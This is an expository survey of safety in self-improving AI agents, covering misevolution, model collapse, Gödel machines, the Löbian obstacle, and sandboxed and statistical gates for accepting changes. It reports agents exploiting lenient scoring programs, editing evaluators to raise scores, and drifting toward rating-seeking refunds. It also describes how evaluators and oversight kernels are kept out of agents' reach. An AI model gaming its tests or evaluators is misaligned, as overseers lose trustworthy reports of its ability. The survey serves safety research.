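A system can get better at its tasks while becoming less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of unintended and harmful change "misevolution". They found it after changes to each of the four parts of a system they examined, which were its weights, memory, tools and workflow.

One coding agent spent three rounds collecting strategies from its work on SWE-bench. With these strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights hadn't changed. In another test, a program optimised an agent's workflow for ordinary coding tasks, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow wrote three answers and combined or selected from them. It tended to favour the more detailed answers, which were often more dangerous when the request was harmful.

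When models were trained on coding tasks they had set themselves, their safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps. An acceptance test that compares each candidate only with the current version can miss a decline like this. If the test allows a loss of one point per change, the system can lose 30 points over 30 changes without failing. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well would catch this.

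Other drift was sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily until sometime between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Shao and colleagues tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the timing is approximate.

The evidence on tools is weaker. On average, agents handled 65.5% of security-sensitive tasks unsafely after creating a tool in an earlier task. But the study used only 25 test cases, each designed around a known type of vulnerability, and didn't compare these agents with ones that hadn't made a tool first.

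Simple repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hold up better.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift with a single number. Their Goal Drift Index combines four kinds of change in a system's output, with these weights:

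- meaning, 0.38
- statistical distribution, 0.29
- structure, 0.21
- vocabulary, 0.12

The index's weights were fitted to human judgements of drift in a small trial. The process stops if the index rises above 0.44.

A small model, Qwen3-8B, worked on 189 tasks for up to 20 improvement cycles each. Its quality score rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, but only 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. On the truthfulness tasks, the model also broke the rules it was supposed to follow 170 times, and more than half of these violations were fabrications.

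These results suggest that drift can stay low over a few cycles, but the index gives too little weight to changes in meaning. If each kind of change is measured from 0 to 1, a complete reversal of meaning adds at most 0.38 to the index. An answer could therefore change from "safe" to "unsafe" and stay below the threshold if its wording and format barely changed. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

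### Training on its own output

The self-trained models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe even when their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The quality of a model's output can also decline. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text the previous one had written. Later models first lost rare content and then made more and more errors, an effect called model collapse.

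A model trained on its predecessor's outputs can lose rare content because the training sample may contain no examples of it. Suppose that 1% of a model's correct solutions use an unusual method, and its successor learns from a random sample of 100 correct solutions. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses the unusual method. With 1,000 solutions the chance is only 0.004%. But a larger sample helps less if the model also judges its own work and tends to reject unusual solutions.

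Model collapse is not inevitable. Shumailov and colleagues found that the damage was much smaller when 10% of the original human data was kept for training. An outside test can also remove wrong answers before training, but it can't restore correct methods that the model no longer produces.

### Why a known failure can persist

Finding a failure doesn't by itself stop the failed program from running. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that decide whether an agent is allowed to act, for example by publishing something on a user's behalf. Language models repeatedly rewrote programs that were initially correct, in most experiments to make them cheaper to run. A program was unsafe if it took an unauthorised action. To count as fully correct, it also had to complete all permitted work, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

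One money-saving change was to store the result of a permission check until the user's access token got a new version number. Programs with shortcuts like this passed every test. The experimenters then introduced new rules. For example, permission could now depend on a grant held elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant cancelled the permission but didn't change the token's version number, so the program kept acting on the stored result. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 were unsafe under the new rules. The slower originals, which checked permission every time, all remained correct.

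The next experiment used archives in 48 separate runs. In 22 of them, a system that ranked programs by their old scores kept choosing an unsafe program to the end, although each of those archives also contained a correct one. Rescoring the archives under the new rules gave programs that were fully correct on the main tests in all 48 runs. On independent tests with new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the old scores were kept.

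A gate can also leave a failed version in place, because many systems keep the incumbent when no candidate passes, even if the incumbent has failed the same tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair 42 failed programs, with two candidates per program. In 14 of the 84 cases (42 per model), neither candidate passed. Keeping the incumbent left all 14 unsafe, while restoring the original program made them all safe.

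Recovery also depended on which version the model edited. Three other models started with 42 failed programs. After six rounds, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the current version, but only one was when they edited the original. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, and one of the other models repaired all of its programs either way.

In the main experiment, systems that ran the full tests from the start ended with fully correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. Systems that could return to any earlier version that passed the current tests did equally well, so safety didn't require giving up the improvements. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a correct original to return to and could write down exactly which actions were allowed. That is much harder for a system that does research.

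### How damage adds up

Suppose that each adopted change has a chance q of seriously breaking the system, and nothing repairs it. If the changes are independent, the probability that the system survives n of them is

(1 − q)^n

With q = 2%, the system survives 50 changes with a probability of only 0.36.

| Chance of serious breakage per change | After 50 changes | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
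| 2% | 0.36 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

A system that adopts one change a day takes about seven weeks to make 50 changes, while one that adopts 20 a day takes two and a half days. Adopting changes faster therefore brings a breakdown sooner, unless the risk per change falls.

The independence assumption is often wrong, and the formula can then overstate or understate the risk. Failures tend to cluster, which makes the formula too pessimistic for most systems. In one test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 14 of 432 selections left an unsafe program running, and all 14 came from three lines of descent. In SAHOO, a single task accounted for 117 of 170 regressions. If half of all systems have a 4% risk per change and the other half have none, the average risk at the start is still 2%, but 56% of the systems survive 50 changes, compared with 36%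 if every system has a 2% risk.

The formula overestimates the probability of survival because it ignores conflicts between changes. *Sports Agent* (2026) notes that individually useful edits may conflict when combined. Fifty changes form 1,225 pairs. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of a serious conflict, on top of the 2% risk from each change, the probability of survival drops from 0.36 to about 0.11.

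A change in the outside world can also break many versions at once. The new permission rules caused 22 programs to fail for a similar reason, so a large archive of versions with the same shortcut would have offered little protection. Once a self-modification has damaged the editing or testing tools, every later modification is more likely to go wrong.

### Why some systems stay stable

A system can improve over a long run of self-modifications. In 80 attempts to change itself, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its best score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. The score fell only twice along the line of versions that led to the best agent. The system kept an archive of its versions, which helped because it could choose which ones to build on.

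One run tested stability harder by having each working agent replace the one before it, whatever its score. According to He, the average change in score was only 0.1 points per measured edit, and the best score in 80 attempts was 23.3%, up from 20% at the start. Harmful changes did not accumulate into a collapse. The system still discarded any agent that could no longer edit code, so it avoided the most dangerous kind of damage.

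Damage that isn't fatal accumulates much less when later changes can repair it. Suppose each change breaks 2% of the tasks a system can do and restores 10% of those it can't. The share of tasks it can do then settles at 10 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 83%, however many changes follow. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) derives general conditions under which accumulated regressions stay bounded in this way. Some losses, such as leaked data, can't be repaired.

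Modular code reduces the number of possible conflicts. If modules interact only through fixed interfaces, a change inside one module can't affect the others as long as the module still behaves as its interface specifies. Suppose the 50 changes fall evenly into ten modules, and conflicts happen only within a module. Then only 100 pairs could conflict instead of 1,225, and the chance of avoiding all conflicts rises from 29% to 90%. Smaller changes are also easier to test and undo. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) follows this approach by instructing the agent to make exactly one focused change, touch as few components as possible, reuse existing interfaces, and leave the tests unchanged.

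Such limits also prevent some improvements. A system that may edit only its prompts can neither break nor improve its message-building code. Of the three methods that Zheng and colleagues compared, AHE could change the most. It suffered the collapse to 6 tasks, but it also made the largest gains on unseen tasks.

Fixed interfaces don't prevent every regression. Zhao and colleagues didn't let the agent change its interface specifications or execution environment, and its bug-repair score still fell from 96% to zero. The cause was a new check that worked as intended for test-writing tasks, but the harness applied it to bug repairs as well.

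## Proving that a change helps before making it

Many of the regressions in the last section got past testing because nobody had tested the case that later failed. A mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built a complete one.

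### How the Gödel machine works

The machine's initial program has two parts. The problem solver acts on the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the whole program, including itself.

The searcher starts from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, they describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
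- the initial program
- the environment, meaning which inputs can follow the machine's outputs and how likely they are
- rewards and costs, including the computing time that each instruction uses
- the utility function, usually the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life

The search for a rewrite then goes through three steps.

1. The searcher runs many small programs, each of which can write out a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. Such a program can add a line to the proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of memory. It therefore can't write an invalid proof.
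2. A checking routine compares the last line of the proof with a fixed pattern, the target theorem. This theorem says that switching to the rewrite at time t has higher expected utility than not switching.
3. If the line matches and there is still enough time before t, the machine sets a switch from 0 to 1. Once t has passed, it hands control to the rewrite, which can change any part of the software.

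In symbols, the target theorem is

u(state at time t, switch = 1) > u(state at time t, switch = 0)

A rewrite can change the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement as measured by the old function. The machine therefore can't adopt a new function just because the new one would give bigger rewards.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

The gates in earlier sections compare a candidate with the current version, so they can accept a small gain that rules out a bigger one later. The Gödel machine compares switching now with letting the current program keep running and searching, so the value of not switching already includes any better rewrite the search might find.

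Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that the machine adopts by proving the target theorem has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. A relaxed version replaces > with ≥, so the machine may also adopt changes that are only as good as waiting.

"Globally optimal" here means optimal relative to the utility function, the axioms, the available time and memory, and the search procedure that the machine started with. A much better program may exist that this search would never reach. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Consistent axioms can still describe the world wrongly, so a valid proof can lead to a harmful change.

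*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that the guarantee also applies to an equivalent procedure for language models. The guarantee would still cover only changes that come with a certified proof of the target theorem.

### A proof that costs more than it saves

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left to run and earns one point for each task it finishes. Each task takes 100 steps, so the machine would finish 10,000 tasks without any search. The only useful rewrite cuts the time per task to 90 steps, but finding a proof that it helps takes 300,000 steps.

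After the search, the machine has 700,000 steps left. It can finish about 7,780 tasks with the rewrite and at most 7,000 without it. The target theorem is true, and the machine is right to switch, but it still finishes about 2,200 fewer tasks than if it had never searched. The theorem compares only the options that remain at time t, so it leaves out the steps already used to find the proof.

In this example the search is worthwhile only if

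cost of the proof < steps left at the start × share of time saved

If a change would save 10% of the remaining steps and 1 million steps remain, the proof that it helps must take fewer than 100,000 steps to be worthwhile. A 300,000-step proof would be too long. With 100 million steps left, the same proof would be well worth doing, because the change would save about 10 million steps.

The utility function accounts for the resources that any further search would use. One of the simplest rewrites Schmidhuber suggests is changing how the machine divides its time between searching and solving problems. But the machine needs a proof for that change too, so its designers have to choose a sensible division at the start.

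### What limits the search for proofs

The search for a proof can be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives more time to shorter ones. If the programs are strings of bits, each extra bit halves a program's share. Suppose the right proof comes from a program of 100 bits, about as long as 12 letters of text, that needs 1,000 steps to write it. The searcher may take around 10^33 steps to find that proof, or tens of billions of years at 10^15 steps a second.

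Schmidhuber calls this search optimal because, as problems get harder, its running time grows no faster than that of the best proof-writing program. That measure ignores constant factors, and here the constant is about 2^100. The machine can rewrite its searcher to be faster, but only after the slow version has found the first proof. The optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so designers could start with a much better one.

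Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some improvements because it can't prove they help, even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber replies that humans face the same limits on what they can prove. But engineers often adopt changes without proof because tests support them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, does the same.

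A related result, Rice's theorem, says that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what arbitrary programs do. Schmidhuber points out that the theorem concerns infinite classes of cases, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. His reply is good in principle, but checking all of those events may still take far too much computation.

The model of the environment is probably the hardest requirement for present-day AI to meet. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, and a short proof shows that it should stop a long set-up phase and start pressing. For a new way of training a language model, the axioms would have to describe how the data changes billions of weights and what users will later ask for, and nobody knows how to write such axioms.

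A proof can be about probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't prevent proving that a change helps. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) says that the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof, and it accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof.

Axioms can also go out of date. A proof could have shown that the permission-check shortcuts described in the last section were safe under the original rules, but it would not have detected the later change to those rules.

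### The Löbian obstacle

A proof that a rewrite helps also has to cover what the rewritten machine does next, including its own later rewrites. Suppose the successor acts only on proofs and uses the same axioms and rules of logic as the current version. The argument for adopting it seems easy: the successor will make only changes it can prove to be good, and whatever it can prove is true, so all its changes will be good.

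Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that the current version can't, in general, prove the second step. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Hugo Löb. It is one of the limits on proof in Yampolskiy's survey, discussed earlier.

If □φ means "φ is provable", the second step says that □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true) for every statement φ that the successor might rely on. Löb's theorem is

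□(□φ → φ) → □φ

If a system can prove that a proof of φ would imply φ, then it can prove φ. For example, a system that could prove that a proof of "0 = 1" would imply 0 = 1 could also prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

If the successor proves that a particular rewrite is good, the current version can still check the proof line by line and reach the same conclusion. But it can't approve all such proofs before seeing them unless it can already prove every conclusion itself, which would mean doing the successor's work in advance.

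The obstacle doesn't block every rewrite. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to justify doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. If the machine spends the time saved on solving problems, it may only need to prove that more problem-solving time is useful. But if it spends the time examining more rewrites, it needs some reason to expect those rewrites to be good, so it faces the obstacle again.

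Adding the second step as an axiom can lead an agent to put off its goal forever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows this with an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed at some point. Each turn, the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is safe. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

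Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. If the agent uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't complete the argument and so presses the button. A solution to the Löbian obstacle must therefore allow safe rewrites without allowing this kind of reasoning.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way to let an agent approve successors by proof is to give each successor weaker axioms. For example, T0 could be ZFC, T1 could be T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, and so on up to T7. An agent using T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T0. Starting above T7 allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many.

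They also describe an endless chain in which each system can trust the next, but only for statements that something checkable holds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", for all t. The statement that somebody will eventually press a button doesn't have this form. The chain also works for comparing total rewards if later rewards count for less and the agent can compute all the quantities involved. The agent can then rewrite itself indefinitely, but it can't trust its successor's other conclusions in the same way.

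Another option is to assume more mathematics. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a version of "if provable, then true" into HOL4, a program that checks proofs. This required assuming a large cardinal, an infinity so large that the standard axioms can't prove it exists. For systems that replace themselves, they needed an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions.

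Changing the logic could also help. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that Löb's theorem holds in any logic that meets certain conditions, including some logics of knowledge. The usual derivation needs statements that refer to their own provability and a system that can reason about its own proofs. A logic that lacks one of these can avoid the theorem, but an agent using it can express less about itself.

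An agent can also stop requiring certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, an earlier probabilistic system ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

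The most practical option may be to limit what the system can change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that can prove theorems but can't act, and suggests that for a self-modifying machine this could mean protecting parts of its code from rewriting. The system then can't make any improvement that requires changing those parts.

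### What formal verification can do today

Formal verification means proving that a program meets an exact specification, with a computer checking the proof. The specification might be that one program can't read another's memory, or that a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, doesn't change what a program does. Such specifications usually cover much less than "this change increases expected utility".

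Both kinds of proof exist for real software. In 2009, researchers completed a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and devices). The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C code and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program.

An agent could rewrite its harness freely while running on a verified kernel. If the hardware works as the proof assumes and the kernel's settings are right, no change to the harness can bypass the kernel's limits on memory access. The agent doesn't need to prove anything about its successor, because it can't edit the kernel.

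*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming system that can change the rules by which it runs programs, provided that each change comes with a proof that programs which already worked will still give the same results. A person, a search program or a language model can propose the change, and Lean, a proof-checking system, checks the proof.

In one example, the system accepts a new rule that lets a number act as a multiplication. The expression (2 3 4), which applies 2 to 3 and 4, now gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6. The rules for accepting changes can also be changed, but only if a gate one level up approves. Lean's small proof-checking core stays fixed.

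This arrangement makes it safer to use a language model to find the proof, which usually takes far more computation than checking it. The model can make any number of mistakes, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Amin argues that machine-generated changes with proofs are becoming practical, but the example is a small programming language, and much of the general theory is still missing. The proof shows only that the new rule does not affect existing programs, so somebody still has to judge whether the rule is useful.

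Formal proof works best for changes that should only make something faster, because the old program can serve as the specification. One example is a faster matrix multiplication kernel that must give exactly the same answers as the old one. Proof is less suited to a new prompt or set of weights, which is meant to change what the system does, because nobody has an exact definition of "better at research" for a proof to use.

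An exact specification can still be wrong. The last section described a check that stopped an agent from repairing bugs, yet did exactly what its design required, so it would have passed a proof of correctness.

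## Testing a change on a copy before adopting it

Most changes to an AI system have no exact specification to base a proof on, so developers usually run a change to find out whether it helps. This is unusually easy with software because copying a harness takes seconds, the copy starts in the same state as the original, and the developers can delete it after the test. A bad change does no lasting harm if it can't affect anything outside the test.

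### Keeping the test separate from the system

A candidate should run in a sandbox, with its own copy of the files and no access to real users' accounts. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that works this way. The agent may edit its prompts, tools, skills and memory, which Ganesan calls the genome. It can't write to the kernel, which contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the version history and the budget. Each test runs in a fresh sandbox that has no network connection by default and never contains passwords. The kernel logs the agent's tool calls, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

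The incumbent should stay unchanged during the test and attempt the same tasks as the candidate. In the first section's example, where the old version solved 50 of 100 tasks and the new one 56, the standard error was about 7 points. Suppose instead that both versions attempted the same 100 tasks, and the new one solved 10 that the old one failed but failed 4 that the old one solved. The standard error would then be about 3.7 points. This is still weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about 9% of the time. *SafeEvolve* (2026) combines this kind of paired test with a rule that each candidate may change only one component of the harness, which makes the cause of a score difference easier to identify.

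An agent that can edit its evaluator can raise its score without getting better at anything. The system in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore keeps all its safeguards in parts the agent can't modify and scans the records of test runs for signs of cheating. But a permanently fixed evaluator may contain mistakes. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows edits to a local evaluator only when its results disagree with those of the real-world evaluator.

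The agent also shouldn't see the tasks that decide whether it passes. In the Infinity Machine, agents see a public score, but a private score on hidden data decides the result when a task has such data. Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round of proposals. Hiding the data didn't always help, because two of the private tests were also exploitable until Ganesan fixed them.

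### Testing in stages

Full tests take a lot of time and compute, and many candidates fail for obvious reasons. A system can avoid much of this work by first running checks that take seconds, such as whether the code compiles and whether the agent can still complete one easy task. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent called SEA, whose gate first tries a new harness on a task that earlier versions could pass. If the candidate shows no promise on that task, the gate rejects it without running the remaining tests.

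Successive halving applies the same idea to many candidates. Despite the name, it can keep any fixed share of them in each round. For example, a system might start with 64 candidates, keep the best quarter each round, and give the survivors four times the budget.

| Round | Candidates | Budget for each | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
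| 4 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

The total is 256 units. Giving all 64 candidates the full 64 units would cost 4,096, or 16 times as much.

The drawback is that an early cut may eliminate the best candidate. Suppose one unit is 25 test tasks, a typical candidate solves half of them, and one candidate is 10 percentage points better than the other 63. With 25 tasks, the standard error of a score is also 10 points. The best candidate has about a 62% chance of surviving the first cut and about a 55% chance of surviving all three. A system can improve these odds by starting with fewer candidates and a bigger first budget. Hyperband, a 2018 method for tuning machine-learning models, tries several such combinations because the right one is hard to know in advance.

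After the sandbox tests, a developer can release the new version to a small share of users first, which engineers call a canary deployment. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends this for harnesses that evolve automatically, along with regression tests on tasks that were not used to design the change. A canary deployment can reveal problems that don't appear in a sandbox, such as those caused by unusual files or very long conversations, but any harm it causes affects real users.

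### When small trials mislead

Some trials rank candidates wrongly even without any noise. Suppose two training recipes would get these scores at different budgets:

| Recipe | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 46 | 50 | 52 |
| B | 35 | 44 | 52 | 58 |

Recipe B is clearly better at full size, but a cut after either of the first two rounds would favour A. A similar reversal can happen with the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Lowering it often gives a quick gain in accuracy, but doing so too early can slow later learning. Some algorithms also show their full advantage only in large models.

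Testing on a small model can also overstate a change's benefit. A prompt that reminds a small model to check its arithmetic may be useless to a larger model that already does so. Harness tests have a similar problem with task length, because a note-taking tool may waste time in a ten-minute task but be essential in a ten-hour one.

A laboratory can check how far to trust its small trials by running a few candidates at full size, including some that the small trials rejected. If the two sizes rank the candidates in mostly the same order, small trials are probably good enough for that kind of change. The laboratory has to repeat the check as its models grow.

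### Choosing lucky candidates

Even when a trial is representative, the winner's score is partly luck, as an earlier section showed. If true quality and test error both follow bell curves, then on average

true lead = measured lead × v ÷ (v + e)

Both leads are measured relative to the average candidate. The variance of the candidates' true quality is v, and the variance of the test error is e.

Suppose 64 candidates vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 100-task test measures each one with a standard error of 5 points. The winner will score about 13 points above average, but its true lead will be only about 1.7 points. With 1,600 tasks each, the winner will score about 5.5 points above average, and its true lead will be about 4 points.

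Testing the winner again on fresh tasks removes this bias, because those tasks were not used to choose it. But if the system keeps trying new candidates, one will eventually pass the second test by luck.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) limits the chance of such a false acceptance over the system's whole life. Wu and colleagues published the first version in 2025 and a revision in 2026. SGM replaces the proof with statistical evidence, as the last section mentioned, and works like this:

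1. The system proposes candidates and screens them on development tasks.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the type of test.
3. The gate sets aside part of a total error budget for this attempt before it sees any results.
4. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same fresh test cases. If the evidence is strong enough, the candidate becomes the new incumbent.
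5. The gate records the budget as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test crashed.

Let δ be the total budget, say 5%. One way to divide it is to give attempt number k an error rate of

α(k) = δ ÷ (k × (k + 1))

This allows a 2.5% chance of a false acceptance on the first attempt, 0.83% on the second and 0.42% on the third. The sum never exceeds 5%, however many attempts follow. If the gate instead allowed 5% every time, 40 useless candidates would have an 87% chance of producing at least one false acceptance, assuming independent tests.

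The theorem requires that each confirmation have a probability of at most α(k) of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. If these limits add up to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting such a candidate is also at most δ. The proof adds up the probabilities and doesn't assume that the attempts are independent, so later candidates can build on what the system learned from earlier ones.

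The guarantee holds only under these conditions:

- The system freezes the candidate before it draws the confirmation cases.
- The candidate can't bypass or change the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the budget.
- The scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay the same.
- The version that goes into use is exactly the one that passed.

A change in the outside world, such as the new permission rules described in an earlier section, violates the third condition. The theorem also covers only the average score, so an accepted change can still cause severe losses on rare tasks.

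Looking at the results repeatedly and stopping when they seem good normally raises the error rate. SGM can avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it, say a quarter, on the candidate in each comparison. The money grows by a quarter when only the candidate succeeds, shrinks by a quarter when only the incumbent does, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 1/α(k) units is at most α(k). In the first attempt, the candidate passes if the money reaches 40 units, which takes at least 17 wins.

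### How many tests a gain requires

For a simpler version of the test, with a fixed number of cases, Wu and colleagues give a number that is always sufficient:

n > (2 ÷ μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

- n is the number of paired tests, each of which runs both versions on one case.
- μ is the true gain, with 0.1 standing for 10 points.
- α is the allowed probability of a false acceptance.
- β is the probability of missing a gain of size μ.

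At an error rate of 5% (α = 0.05) and a power of 80% (β = 0.2), the squared term is about 9. Detecting a 10-point gain then takes about 1,800 paired tests, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 45,000. These numbers rise more slowly as the error budget shrinks than as the gain shrinks. By the tenth attempt, α has fallen to 0.045%, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 82,000 tests.

These figures are cautious because the formula allows for the largest possible variation in the results. If the two versions differ on only 20% of the cases, a standard approximation gives about 3,100 paired tests for the 2-point gain. That is about six times the size of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems. At the 50 cents per task assumed earlier, running both versions would cost about $3,100, compared with $45,000 for the cautious figure.

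### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a small problem where they knew the true effect of every change. A program calculated 36 integrals, and each change altered how finely it divided them. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each rule, with a screening test of only eight cases.

| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired tests per run |
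|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

SGM prevented every false acceptance in these runs, but it needed 8.9 times as many tests as screening alone and raised the final score by less than 2 points. The separate 5% tests did just as well and required slightly less testing, so this experiment provides no evidence that a lifetime error budget helps. With a stricter accuracy requirement for the integrals, screening alone also made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as SGM with less than a third of the testing.

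The budget did matter in simulations with noisier results. SGM made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate tests. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, so preventing them did little for performance. SGM also rejected more of the useful changes. In a setting where the largest possible gain was 0.10, it adopted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, while separate tests adopted 1.30.

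In another experiment, the system twice trained three branches of a real image classifier with different learning rates and selected the best. The first winner gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on the confirmation images, so SGM adopted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images, but the gain disappeared on confirmation. In 25,000 random draws, the candidate was right and the incumbent wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so SGM rejected the candidate. On images that the researchers had held back until the end, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent.

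The 2026 revision no longer counts some older runs, including one on the CIFAR-10 image set, as certified improvements, because the error bounds in the original graphs don't support the decision to accept the changes.

The revision also proves that a shrinking budget can stop improvement. Under certain conditions, including a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from one attempt can be, SGM will adopt only a finite number of changes, even if good candidates keep coming. The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of when improvement would stop, and a system that gathers more evidence per attempt over time could avoid stopping.

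### Protecting existing abilities

SGM compares two averages, so it doesn't distinguish between repairing failures and breaking things that worked. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, an analysis also known as Safe Harness, treat the two separately. They show that

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

- Z is the share of tasks that the incumbent fails.
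- L is the amount that changes on those tasks add to the overall score.
- D is the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks it solves.

If an agent fails 40% of its tasks and D may be as high as 5 points, the repairs must add more than 3 points to the overall score. The Two-Gate rule accepts a candidate only if L is high enough and D low enough to guarantee a gain after allowing for measurement error.

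This caution limits how far the agent can improve, because the rule counts the full allowance for D as a loss. Suppose that every task is a pass or a fail, the allowance is 5 points and the total measurement error is 3 points. Once the agent solves more than about 92% of its tasks, fixing all the remaining failures would gain less than the 8 points subtracted for losses and error, so the rule rejects even a candidate that fixes them all and breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that can get past this limit by using each candidate's measured losses instead of the full allowance. Smaller gains still take more tests to confirm.

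In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, a strict gate rejected almost all of the 288 candidates that three methods produced. Only 2 passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks in each of four settings, although 26% to 39% of each method's candidates met the target for repairs and stability on separate audit tasks. One rejected candidate had an estimated L of 14.6 points, above the required 5, but the lower end of its error range was 3.8. Further tests supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks, so the gate had probably rejected a real improvement for lack of evidence.

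But the gap between 2 candidates and roughly a third of them overstates the loss, because a candidate could meet the target and still be worse overall. The target allowed an average change of up to 50 points on tasks the agent had already solved. The audit figures are also imprecise, with 90% intervals that range from 3% to 65% across the three methods.

### Gates in working agents

Adopting a change can alter the tasks and data that an agent encounters next. To allow for this, SEA's gate subtracts an estimate of the shift from the measured gain. Its error budget covers an unlimited number of attempts. Sengupta took each statistical method from published work but acknowledges that the combination has not been proven safe. The gate may also reject changes indefinitely.

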